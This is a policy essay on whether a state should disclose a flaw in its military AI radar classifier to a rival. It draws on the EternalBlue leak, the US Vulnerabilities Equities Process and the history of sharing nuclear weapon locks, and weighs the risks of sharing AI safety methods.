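WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. Estimates of the damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion or more. NotPetya looked similar but destroyed data, and the White House put its cost at over $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

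Both attacks came after the patch, so the NSA's secrecy was only part of the reason they did so much harm. Britain's National Audit Office found that infected parts of the National Health Service had been using unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, although officials had sent alerts in March and April. But computer owners had only 59 days before the first attack to install a patch that the NSA could have made possible years earlier.

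An example with invented numbers shows how to separate the effects of late disclosure and neglect. Suppose that owners never patch one computer in ten, and that every two months they patch half of the others that are still exposed. When WannaCry began, two months after Microsoft released its patch, about 55 per cent of computers would still have been exposed. Had the NSA warned Microsoft five years earlier, only the neglected 10 per cent would have been. Late disclosure would then account for 45 of the 55 percentage points, and neglect for the other 10. The true shares are unknown, and an early patch would have carried its own risk, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

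Even perfect patching would not have prevented all the damage from NotPetya. The attackers first spread it through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it also stole passwords, which let it move from an infected computer to patched ones. In both attacks, the theft gave the attackers a finished weapon that skilled engineers had tested for years, rather than just knowledge of a flaw.

The NSA had already risked exposing its tools by using them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of some NSA tools by March 2016, a year before the patch, and had probably copied them from an attack it observed. State A would run the same risk if it tried out the radar flaw in an exercise or a skirmish.

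### The American and Chinese procedures

American officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw. "Equities" refers to the competing interests of different agencies. The process existed before the attacks, which increased the pressure to explain it. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the loss of the government's hacking tools had heightened worries that it was hoarding flaws. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes technology experts' demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers' leaks.

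The United States Government (2017) published the process's charter on 15 November. Its default is to disclose a newly discovered flaw unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The review board has members from ten bodies:

- the Office of Management and Budget and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence;
- the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce;
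- the Central Intelligence Agency.

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, has much to gain from keeping flaws secret, yet it also runs the board's secretariat and manages its paperwork.

An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation, and the other agencies have five working days to respond. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't, and a dissenting agency can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the manufacturer within seven working days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the case each year. It can also choose something in between, such as telling allies in secret or giving out protective advice without describing the flaw.

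Some flaws never reach the review board. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a dead attacker's iPhone but did not submit the flaw for review, because it had not bought the technical details. An AI flaw might also go unreviewed if a government learned of it under a confidentiality agreement with a company.

The US government has published few figures on how many flaws it discloses or keeps secret. Its first official annual count, released in early 2025, showed that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had first come up for review in earlier years. The count did not include the number kept. In 2015 the NSA claimed to have disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that passed through its internal review, but an agency could have reached that percentage while keeping the most dangerous flaws, such as EternalBlue.

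Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them, which makes the government one of the first to know. The rule also restricts publication before a patch exists and forbids people to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly reported to it a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software. An Alibaba engineer had found the flaw and reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j.

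Officials can use such reports to get products repaired or to exploit the flaws before anyone repairs them. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the reports reached part of China's main intelligence service. If State B had a similar rule and State A quietly warned the company that makes State B's radars, State B's government would also learn of the flaw within two days.

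### The American criteria applied to the radar flaw

The American charter groups its criteria under defence, intelligence and military use, commerce, and international relations. State A could assess its radar flaw against them in that order.

When officials consider defence, they ask how widely people use the product, how serious the harm could be, whether an enemy could exploit the flaw, how likely others are to find it, and whether anyone can repair or work around it. Both states use the flawed model, and one error could kill everyone on an airliner. State B could exploit the flaw against State A's unrepaired batteries. Crews can work around it by checking every alarm by hand. These answers favour a quick repair at home, followed by a warning to State B.

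Military use is a weak reason for State A to keep the flaw secret, because the surprise would probably work only once and State A has other ways to attack an air-defence battery. An intelligence agency that had used a flaw productively for five years, as the NSA had with EternalBlue, would have a much stronger reason to stay silent.

The commercial criterion concerns the damage to business if people learn that the government knew about the flaw. State A's airlines would not forgive their government for letting them fly past an air-defense battery that it knew might mistake their planes for bombers.

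The international criterion strengthens the case for disclosure. If State B shot down an airliner carrying citizens of several countries, and those countries learned that State A had known why this might happen, they would hold State A partly responsible.

Given these answers, State A should disclose the flaw and what triggers it once it has repaired its own batteries. Until then, it could follow the charter's middle course and advise State B to keep a person checking every alarm, without saying why.

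The charter's criteria don't cover sharing a fix. When the NSA reports a flaw to Microsoft, Microsoft writes the patch, and the patch doesn't improve an enemy's weapons. State A, however, would have to supply the fix for State B's weapon itself, so it would need to add a criterion on how much the fix would strengthen a rival.

### Why flaws in AI models are harder to disclose

A programmer can usually trace a software flaw to particular lines of code, change them and check that the attack no longer works. A flaw that an AI model has learned lies in millions or billions of numerical parameters that nobody wrote by hand. State A's engineers can retrain their model on more of the troublesome radar returns, but they can't be sure that this removes the error in all similar conditions or doesn't create another elsewhere. Developers have no complete fix for some flaws, such as how easily people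 can talk chatbots out of their safeguards.

Normally, whoever finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and publishes after the patch. If there will never be a patch, the finder could wait forever, but publishing at once would give attackers a method that keeps working. Officials would have to base the decision to warn on whether people can protect themselves in some other way, as State B's crews can with their manual checks.

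State A may also have no single manufacturer to warn. Developers who use similar data and methods can produce models with the same flaw, and an input designed to fool one model often fools others. State A might need to warn several governments and a dozen companies, any of which could leak the warning before the others acted.

Retraining may bring a flaw back. Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers try to repair the same flaw, that each has an 80 per cent chance of success, and that a successful repair has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each later round of retraining. After three rounds, a given model is free of the flaw with probability

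0.8 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.58.

If the results are independent, the chance that all five models are free of the flaw is 0.58⁵, or about 7 per cent. The developers could do much better by testing for the flaw after every round. State A should therefore include the test in its warning, even if it withholds its own radar recordings.

A 2025 American paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, addresses part of this problem. It proposes standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a centre that would pass reports to every developer whose models might share the flaw. The centre would handle shared flaws well, but the proposal is meant for outside researchers who want to report a flaw, while the equities process is for agencies that may want to keep one secret.

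The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for federal agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector "as appropriate", using existing channels for software flaws. It did not define what was appropriate or set out a review board and criteria for deciding. Companies in a rival state would be unlikely to benefit from this sharing.

An AI version of the American process would need rules for flaws that have no patch, a list of developers to warn, and a new review whenever a major model is retrained. Its board would also need people who could judge military reliability and civilian safety together. If State A's air force decided alone, it would probably give more weight to its own batteries than to other countries' airliners.

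### What failed secrets cannot prove

Chernobyl and EternalBlue are famous because they ended badly. If a government discovered a flaw, kept it secret, repaired its own systems and never suffered a leak, historians may not know about it. These two disasters therefore cannot show how often secrecy fails, because we don't know how many such secrets governments have kept.

A 2017 RAND study of more than 200 software exploits, whose underlying flaws had been unknown to the public, found that they lasted 6.9 years on average. Outsiders found about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a typical stockpile each year. In the earlier formula for how long a secret lasts, that rate would make m, the average time until rediscovery, about 17 years. A delay that long supports secrecy far more than the few months by which open AI models trail closed ones. But the exploits came from one private source, and the study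 predates the AI tools that now find software flaws much faster. The rediscovery rate also doesn't count theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue.

The best case for secrecy comes from cryptography. By 1974 engineers at IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages with chosen differences and studying how those differences affect the output. They were designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard in 1977, and they chose its internal tables to resist the attack. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the reason secret because publishing it would have taught other countries a powerful way to break codes. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two academics in Israel, published the method in 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith explained the design choices and the secrecy in 1994.

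Differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers, stayed secret for about sixteen years, and throughout that time the Data Encryption Standard protected all its users against it. But the secrecy also led outsiders to suspect that the standard's unexplained tables concealed a back door, and designers elsewhere produced ciphers that proved weak against the method, such as Japan's FEAL.

IBM and the NSA could protect people without telling them anything because those people used the repaired cipher. State A can likewise protect aircraft that fly past its own batteries, but not those that fly past State B's, because State B will keep using the flawed model until somebody tells it about the flaw or an accident reveals it.

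## Sharing safety methods with a rival: the record of nuclear weapon locks

State A may decide to help State B and still fail, because a safety method protects people only once its recipients can make it work.

In the early 1960s the United States developed the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It had good reason to want other nuclear states to have such locks, since one unauthorised launch could start a war. Yet it treated these states very differently. It told the Soviet Union about the idea, refused China's requests for help, gave Pakistan simpler equipment, and worked with Russia on the safety of actual warheads.

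*Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 study by political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares these four cases using archives and 20 interviews. Hostility between countries does not explain the pattern well. The United States volunteered the idea of the lock to the Soviet Union around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, but it kept advanced locks from Pakistan even after the two countries became partners against al-Qaeda in 2001. Ding argues that the outcome depends on how complex a technique is and, for complex techniques, on whether the two countries' engineers already trust each other from earlier work.

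### Simple locks and complex ones

The earliest locks were fairly simple and completed a circuit needed to arm the weapon when a soldier entered a short code. A four-digit code has only 10,000 combinations, so a thief who tried one every ten seconds would find it within about 28 hours. Later locks had longer codes and disabled the weapon after a few wrong attempts. With a six-digit code and five attempts, a thief who guesses has a 5 in a million chance of unlocking the weapon.

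A thief with tools could also open the case and run a wire around the lock. Engineers therefore built later locks deep inside the warhead, where a thief could hardly reach them without breaking the weapon. Installing such a lock requires knowing how the firing circuit works and how the parts around it fit together. An American who helped a foreign colleague install one would learn about the foreign warhead and would probably reveal something about American ones.

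Other safety features are even harder to separate from a weapon's design. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Siegfried Hecker, 2026) describes one called one-point safety. A warhead is one-point safe if an accidental detonation of its high explosive at any single point would produce no significant nuclear yield. Designers can't add this to a finished warhead because it depends on the shape and materials of the core.

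Complex techniques also require tacit knowledge. Suppose a technique has ten steps, and an engineer working from a written description has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If an experienced visitor raises the chance for each step to 99 per cent, the chance of getting all ten right rises to about 90 per cent. For a technique with a single step, the visitor would raise the chance of success only from 90 to 99 per cent.

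In Ding's theory, a state can pass a simple technique to an enemy in a speech, because the enemy's engineers can work out the rest without help. To share a complex technique, engineers from both sides have to meet repeatedly and discuss matters close to the design of their weapons. Officials will allow such meetings only if they trust the people involved, and Ding thinks this trust comes mainly from earlier technical work on less sensitive subjects.

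### The Soviet Union, 1961–1963

American officials first wanted locks because they worried about their own weapons on allied bases. According to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, two of its consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, began to study the devices in 1960. After inspecting NATO installations, a subcommittee recommended them to the president. Kennedy agreed, and in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* of 6 June 1962 he committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those meant for American forces.

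Six months later John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan. Americans also passed the idea to Soviet contacts at a meeting in Chicago and through Pugwash, a network of scientists from both sides of the Cold War who met informally. Soviet engineers learned that a coded lock was possible and that the Americans thought it worth having. The Americans shared no circuit diagrams, but the Soviet engineers already knew their own warheads well enough to design a lock.

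The United States was still developing its own locks when McNaughton gave his speech. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority only in March 1963. American officials could safely speak this early because the Soviet Union could not exploit the mere idea of a lock. State A is in the same position if it announces only that radar classifiers misread airliners.

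Ding counts this as a successful transfer of a simple technique. The Soviet Union later put coded locks on its weapons, but historians rely partly on inference when they say it got the idea from the Americans. Soviet leaders had always kept warheads under tight political control and might have invented the lock without help. The case is stronger evidence that the United States was willing to share a simple idea with an enemy than that sharing it changed the enemy's behavior.

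### China, before and after 1990

Ding's Chinese case covers 1990 to 1999, but China had asked for help earlier. Agnew, who had studied the lock for Congress in 1960 and later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen in the early 1980s. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, and he took the request back to Washington. According to Hecker, Department of Energy officials said the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, and Agnew thought their refusal was very short-sighted.

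The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a poor excuse for withholding lock technology from China. It forbids nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, but it counts China as a nuclear power because China exploded one before 1967, in 1964. American secrecy law, which restricts sharing information about weapon design, was a more serious obstacle.

China repeatedly asked the United States again for help with nuclear weapon locks during the 1990s. Ding found that American officials feared they would teach China to bypass American locks. This fear made more sense for advanced locks than for the basic idea of a lock. If a lock's strength lies entirely in its code, an enemy who knows everything else about it still can't open it. But explaining a lock whose strength also depends on where its wires run may reveal how to bypass it.

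Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997. In a May 1994 white paper for the Department of Energy, he and his colleagues judged that China had built its warheads mainly for reliability and kept them safe through operating rules. The warheads apparently had neither one-point safety nor insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. China thus relied on its soldiers to follow procedures, much as State B relies on its crews to check each alarm. The white paper also suggested that Russia might already have helped China with locks.

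Hecker visited China's weapons laboratory at Mianyang that October and found its scientists interested in working on warhead safety. He recommended starting with basic scientific research to build trust, and included weapons safety in the programme. But the State Department limited the first cooperation to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. A committee from six parts of the government supervised the laboratories' contacts, because many in Washington worried about espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

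Work within these limits went slowly. The two sides started workshops in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to guard and account for nuclear materials. The two countries' specialists were still far from redesigning a firing circuit together, since their glossary of terms was, according to Ding, still under review that year.

The contacts between the weapons laboratories ended because of the Cox report, in which a House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China in 1999 of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, but thought it had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also asked for an assessment of the laboratory contacts, noting their potential value for safety.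 Congress and the agencies discouraged the contacts anyway, and China broke them off.

Chinese and American scientists tried to resume their cooperation in 2004. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of developing and making China's nuclear weapons, asked for an American letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get his government to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Hecker reports that neither the Bush nor the Obama administration would put both words in writing, and the programme never restarted.

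The United States had withheld its knowledge of warhead safety, but by then China had improved its warheads without American help. China claimed to have demonstrated insensitive high explosives, a safety feature, in its last nuclear test, on 29 July 1996. But the tests of those years also gave it smaller and lighter warheads, which would later let it put several on one missile.

### Pakistan, 1998–2003

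Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that terrorists or rogue officers might seize one. The United States put together an aid package worth about $100 million. It consisted of basic equipment for guarding weapons and materials, such as night-vision goggles and radiation detectors, but not advanced locks.

Guards can use night-vision goggles without revealing how a warhead works, but an advanced lock would have required American engineers to learn about Pakistani warheads. Pakistan also feared that an American lock would contain a kill switch, a hidden means of disabling its weapons in a war with India. The Americans had their own reasons to hold back, including a legal objection that had been weak in China's case but was strong in this one because Pakistan is not a nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

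Pakistani officials later said they had fitted their own coded locks. If so, the idea of the lock had again spread without the hardware, but outsiders can't inspect the locks to see how good they are.

### Russia, 1994–2007

American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union broke up. They worked on basic physics and on securing nuclear materials that Russia's bankrupt laboratories could barely afford to guard. In 1994 the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which let their specialists discuss the safety of the weapons themselves. One joint monitoring project, TOBOS, lasted for years.

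Monitoring a warhead is delicate because a sensor close enough to detect a problem may also record how the weapon is built. Engineers have to agree on what to measure, how precisely, and who will see the results. The same difficulty makes it hard for one state to verify another's warheads. In Ding's account, the Americans and Russians could discuss these questions because they had already spent years working together on less sensitive subjects.

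They also used negative guidance, in which an adviser tells foreign engineers which of their ideas are wrong without revealing the right design. Suppose the Russians were considering eight equally plausible designs, only one of which would work. An American who named the right one would give away log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, but if he only ruled out one wrong design, he would give away log₂(8/7), or about 0.2 bits. Ruling out all seven wrong designs would reveal as much as naming the right one, but he could stop at any point before then.

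This method suits engineers who are already close to the answer. If the Russians had not thought of the right design, the American could have rejected all their ideas without bringing them any closer to it. The Russians also had to describe their ideas first, so the American learned a good deal about the people he was advising.

The United States had used negative guidance before. From the early 1970s, American officials secretly used it to advise French weapon designers on missiles, warheads and safety, as the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989. The case shows how engineers can share complex knowledge without handing over designs. It is weaker evidence of what a government will do for a rival, because France was an ally, though it had left NATO's military command in 1966.

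The table sets out the four cases as Ding's theory would sort them.

| Case | What the recipient wanted or could use | Earlier work between engineers | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | The idea of a coded lock, which is simple | Very little | Shared it openly |
| China, 1990–1999 | Advanced locks and safer warheads, which are complex | Some, mostly outside weapons | Refused |
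| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Guarding equipment, which is simple, and advanced locks | Very little | Gave the equipment but not the locks |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Methods of warhead safety and monitoring, which are complex | Close contact from 1992 | Shared some of them |

### How far the cases support the theory

Four cases can't settle much. In three of them the recipient could have used complex techniques, and the United States shared such techniques only with Russia. Even if earlier technical work made no difference, there would be a one-in-three chance that the single success would involve the country with the closest laboratory ties. The United States was also the sender in all four cases, so its secrecy laws and congressional politics affected every result.

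Russia differed from China in other ways that could explain the outcome. In 1994 the United States was paying to protect Russian weapons from theft, and many Americans no longer thought of Russia as a rival. Russia was also the technical equal of the United States, so officials had less reason to fear that sharing would help it catch up. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, compared with 45 or 46 for China. Hecker writes that Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China clearly had more to learn.

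Politicians decided how much technical contact there would be, which is the hardest problem for Ding's argument. Hecker had friendly colleagues in China, an invitation to return and a list of projects. The State Department narrowed the list, Congress frightened everyone away from the projects, and the two governments then failed to agree on the wording of a letter. If trust between engineers depends on political permission, it can't be a cause separate from politics. Hecker had argued for the programme for years and may exaggerate how much it would have achieved, but a lack of technical trust doesn't easily explain the dispute over the letter.

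Technical contact can also come before political agreement. American and Chinese scientists exchanged about five delegations a year each way between 1972 and 1977, before their governments established full diplomatic relations in 1979. The historian Pete Millwood, whom Hecker cites, argues that these exchanges helped bring about the agreement. Politics and technical contact seem to have reinforced each other, so it is very difficult to say how much either contributed.

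Comparing two kinds of cooperation with China helps a little, because the general state of relations was the same for both. In 1998 American laboratories were showing Chinese officials how to account for nuclear materials, while warhead safety was still off the agenda. Accounting for materials means weighing, sealing and recording them, and an expert can teach it without discussing how a bomb works. Ding's theory predicts this difference. But the State Department had its own policy reasons for preferring non-proliferation work, so complexity may have been only part of the reason.

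Close contact doesn't guarantee cooperation on safety either. Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories have worked together since 1992, but Hecker found many Russian publications about their joint scientific work and few references to nuclear safety or security. If his 1994 guess about Russian help with locks was right, that help left little public evidence. Laboratories that trust each other may prefer to work on better weapons rather than on safety.

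Contact did help Americans convince Chinese specialists of a danger. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues replied that it wasn't a problem in their country. He needed several visits and workshops to persuade them to do more before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The two countries then improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive materials. A state that sends its rival a single warning about an AI flaw should expect a similar first reply, even if the warning is correct.

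Some of these channels have survived. Experts from the United States and China met on 28 and 29 July 2026 at the training centre near Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier. They met even though strategic competition has derailed official cooperation between the two countries on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats.

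### From warheads to radar software

Jason Matheny and the US National Security Commission on AI, of which he was a member, have called for an AI equivalent of the permissive action link. Taken literally, this would be a device that stops an AI weapon from firing until someone with authority enters a code. It would protect against thieves and mutinous officers, but it would not stop a crew from mistakenly firing on one of State A's airliners, because the crew would have the authority and the code and would believe what the screen showed.

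Such a lock would also be easier to remove from software than from a warhead. Anyone who stole a model's parameters could run them on another computer without the lock, unless engineers had tied the model to particular hardware. State A's fix is more like insensitive high explosives, which change the inside of a weapon to make an accident less likely. The fix may also lead the owner to relax the rules that had kept the weapon safe, which is again risk compensation.

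AI techniques are in one respect much easier to transfer than nuclear ones. State A could send the code for its training method in a few seconds, and State B's engineers could run it hundreds of times. Warhead designers cannot experiment so freely. Trial and error replaces tacit knowledge wherever mistakes are easy to see. In the earlier example, an engineer with a written description had a 35 per cent chance of getting ten steps right. If mistakes in nine of the steps are obvious and the engineer can correct them, the chance rises to 90 per cent, as high as with the experienced visitor.

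Mistakes in testing are the easiest to miss. Suppose State B's engineers record 1,000 radar returns from each of 200 flights, mix them together, and set aside a fifth for the test. Almost every flight will then appear in both the training data and the test, so the model can score very well by recognising particular flights and still misidentify the next airliner. An experienced tester would instead set aside whole flights, 40 of the 200, and might think this too obvious to write down. In that case, State B would have followed the written procedure and still received a high score for a dangerous model.

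Vocabulary can also cause trouble, as it did for the specialists with their glossary. In the invented figures used earlier, State B's flawed model labelled 90 of 900 airliners as military and raised 180 alarms. One engineer would report an error rate of 10 per cent, the share of airliners mislabelled, while another would report 50 per cent, the share of alarms that were false. With the fix, the model mislabelled 9 airliners and raised 99 alarms, so the same two rates fell to 1 per cent and 9 per cent. If State A announced that its fix had cut the error rate to 9 per cent of alarms, State B's engineers might compare this with their own 10 per cent of airliners and conclude that the fix was hardly worth having.

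According to an essay in The Republic of Agora (2025), missing technical details and inadequate terminology often obstruct discussion of how to verify AI systems in nuclear command. State A could share a short list of definitions and worked examples with almost no effort and without revealing anything about its radars.

The last step, fitting a repaired model into a working battery, is the closest to installing a lock inside a warhead. State B's radar may have a different resolution or frequency from State A's, so the same training method may need different settings. State B's engineers must also decide how confident the model has to be before it raises an alarm and how long the crew has to respond. To advise on those choices, State A's engineers would need to know how the decision to fire is made in State B's battery, which State B would be reluctant to reveal. State A's engineers could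 use negative guidance, telling State B which of its proposed changes had failed in State A's tests, but State B would still have to describe its proposals.

On Ding's scale, the advice to test classifiers on unfamiliar radar returns is as simple as the idea of a coded lock, and State A could give it in a speech. The test procedure is moderately complex. State B could follow good written instructions using its own recordings, but it would probably need some contact with experts to avoid mistakes that inflate the score.

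The basic idea of the fix, training on more of the troublesome returns, fits in a sentence, and State B's engineers would understand it at once. Making it work in State B's batteries is complex and involves the weapon's design. But State B already has capable engineers and a similar system, so its position is closer to Russia's in 1994 than to China's. State A therefore shouldn't count on State B's lack of tacit knowledge to prevent it from using the fix for long after the method is published.

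Working together in person would speed up State B's repairs, but would also teach its engineers more than how to make them. Hecker thinks that Chinese visitors to American weapons laboratories cared less about particular secrets than about how the laboratories trained people and tied experiments to computer models. China later built similar institutions, including a graduate school inside its weapons laboratory that had 1,266 students by the end of 2021. If State B's engineers spent a few months with State A's testers, they would learn how to look for flaws in every classifier they built afterwards. That would protect more airliners, but would also improve State B's other weapons.

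## Choosing which AI safety methods to share, and in what form

State A could share what it knows about a single flaw by publishing a paper, handing over a set of radar recordings or sending its engineers on a visit. State B would gain very different amounts from each, so State A has to choose the form of its help as well as the content.

### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which working with a rival on AI safety could harm a state:

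1. The work could advance AI everywhere, because some safety methods also improve performance.
2. It could help the rival catch up.
3. It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as a country's digital infrastructure.
4. It could give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rated four kinds of work against these risks. Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including rules on what counts as an incident and who should hear about it. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use, and evaluations are methods of testing models.

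| Kind of work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets the rival do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

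Protocols get the lowest ratings because writing them mostly involves organising what everyone already knows and doesn't require access to anyone's AI systems. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes push for international standards that favour their own products.

Verification is also a fairly good candidate for sharing, because a check can confirm a claim without revealing much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states could fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each host knew in advance how much its visitors could see. It might be harder to limit what inspectors see at AI facilities, since someone who enters a data centre to count chips may also notice its security systems. A rival that helped to build the checking software could also hide a way to fake compliance in it.

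Sharing infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A rival could use computers meant for safety experiments to train a dangerous model, although its partners might notice. The risk of sharing an evaluation depends on what it tests. Testers can check whether a model repeats common falsehoods without any secret information, but judging whether it can help with a biological weapon requires specialist knowledge.

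### How much the ratings can bear

The ratings are almost entirely judgement, because Bucknall and colleagues reasoned from examples and did not count leaks or measure how much a rival had gained from past cooperation. Some of the examples are solid evidence. For instance, researchers have measured how much certain prompting techniques improve a model's answers, which supports the worry that sharing evaluation methods can help a rival. The Open Skies comparison is weaker, because a camera's resolution is much easier to limit than what an inspector notices.

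The lowest ratings also assume that the participants choose their subjects well. Protocols pose a minimal risk of exposing secrets because negotiators can leave out anything sensitive, but a state that wanted a protocol for testing air-defence software could not leave out the sensitive parts. A shared standard may also have let one participant do damage in cryptography. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, became part of an international standard in 2005. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had promoted it in order to break other people's encryption, and NIST then advised against using it.

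Bucknall and colleagues deliberately did not assess the benefits of each kind of work, so their table cannot show what is most worth sharing. Some protocols may be safe to share mainly because a rival would learn nothing new from them. Sceptics may also note that one of the two lead authors works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

State A could treat its test procedure as a protocol and its radar recordings as part of an evaluation on a sensitive subject. Its fix is a training method, which fits none of the four kinds of work, but the main risk of sharing it is clearly that State B would catch up.

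### Six forms of transfer

Open publication usually reveals the least, because the state controls every word and its rival can't ask follow-up questions. However, the state can't take anything back, and every other government and criminal group can read it too. China openly published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), the document updates China's classification of AI risks and recommends technical safeguards. American engineers can learn from it which dangers Chinese officials take seriously, but not how any Chinese model failed its tests.

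A shared vocabulary and test protocol reveal slightly more, because the two sides discuss the wording. If State A insisted on a separate category for errors in bad weather, State B might guess that State A's systems have trouble in those conditions. Shared terms can still prevent misunderstandings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by Chinese, Western and other scientists, defines verification as showing that a system meets its specification. Bucknall and colleagues use the word mainly for checking what others claim about their systems. Without a shared definition, two delegations could agree to cooperate on verification and then work on different problems.

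Companies in both countries have adopted safety protocols, but they have no common protocol. Developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and a Chinese government think tank later announced that 17 companies had signed its own set of commitments.

State A could also send the radar recordings as a test set, without the fix. The recordings would reveal the trigger conditions and something about State A's radars, but State A might not need to send many. Suppose State B's model mislabels one airliner in ten under the bad conditions. If State A sends recordings of 30 separate flights, the chance that the model makes no mistakes is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, so a small set would almost certainly show the flaw. Testing a repair takes far more recordings. State B would need about 300 flights without an error to be 95 per cent confident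 that the repaired model mislabels fewer than one airliner in a hundred. State A could send the 30 recordings and let State B record the 300 flights itself.

Researchers openly share test data on less sensitive subjects, such as the aerial dataset that DARPA and the US Army helped fund. For sensitive tests, engineers have built early versions of secure enclaves, sealed computing environments where a tester can run a model on private questions without showing them to the model's owner. State B could learn its score this way without seeing State A's recordings. But if State B could submit many slightly different models, it might work out the trigger conditions from changes in its score.

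In joint testing on a neutral model, both sides test a system that belongs to neither and compare results. State A's engineers could choose a simple classifier trained on civilian radar data. State B would see how they design tests and investigate strange results. State A would risk improving State B's testing of every other weapon, and State A's choice of test might reveal what it had found.

Allied governments have already tested models together. In 2024 the international network of AI safety institutes ran a pilot exercise using Britain's Inspect software and Singapore's Moonshot. The British and American institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Such cooperation is fragile even among allies. The Trump administration lifted its block on early British access to American models only on 11 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body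 to oversee advanced AI*.

There is no public case of the American and Chinese governments testing a model together. The nearest examples involve rival companies. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. They nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*). Public models suit such exercises because a company gives its competitor little beyond what any customer can already use.

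An exchange of specialists is harder to control, because visitors pick up tacit knowledge and either side may try to recruit the other's people. It can also have effects well beyond what anyone planned. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI capabilities around the world. That was ordinary commercial research, but engineers who met to discuss safety could also come up with ideas for improving performance.

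Sharing the method itself gives the rival something it can use immediately, which in State A's case means a better weapon. No government is publicly known to have given a rival an unpublished technique for making AI more reliable, although companies and universities regularly publish such techniques.

### What scientists from rival countries have exchanged

Experts can meet even when their governments won't, in what diplomats call track II talks because the participants are unofficial and can't commit their governments to anything. Many of these meetings end with a public statement, which reveals more about what the scientists want governments to do than about any knowledge they exchanged.

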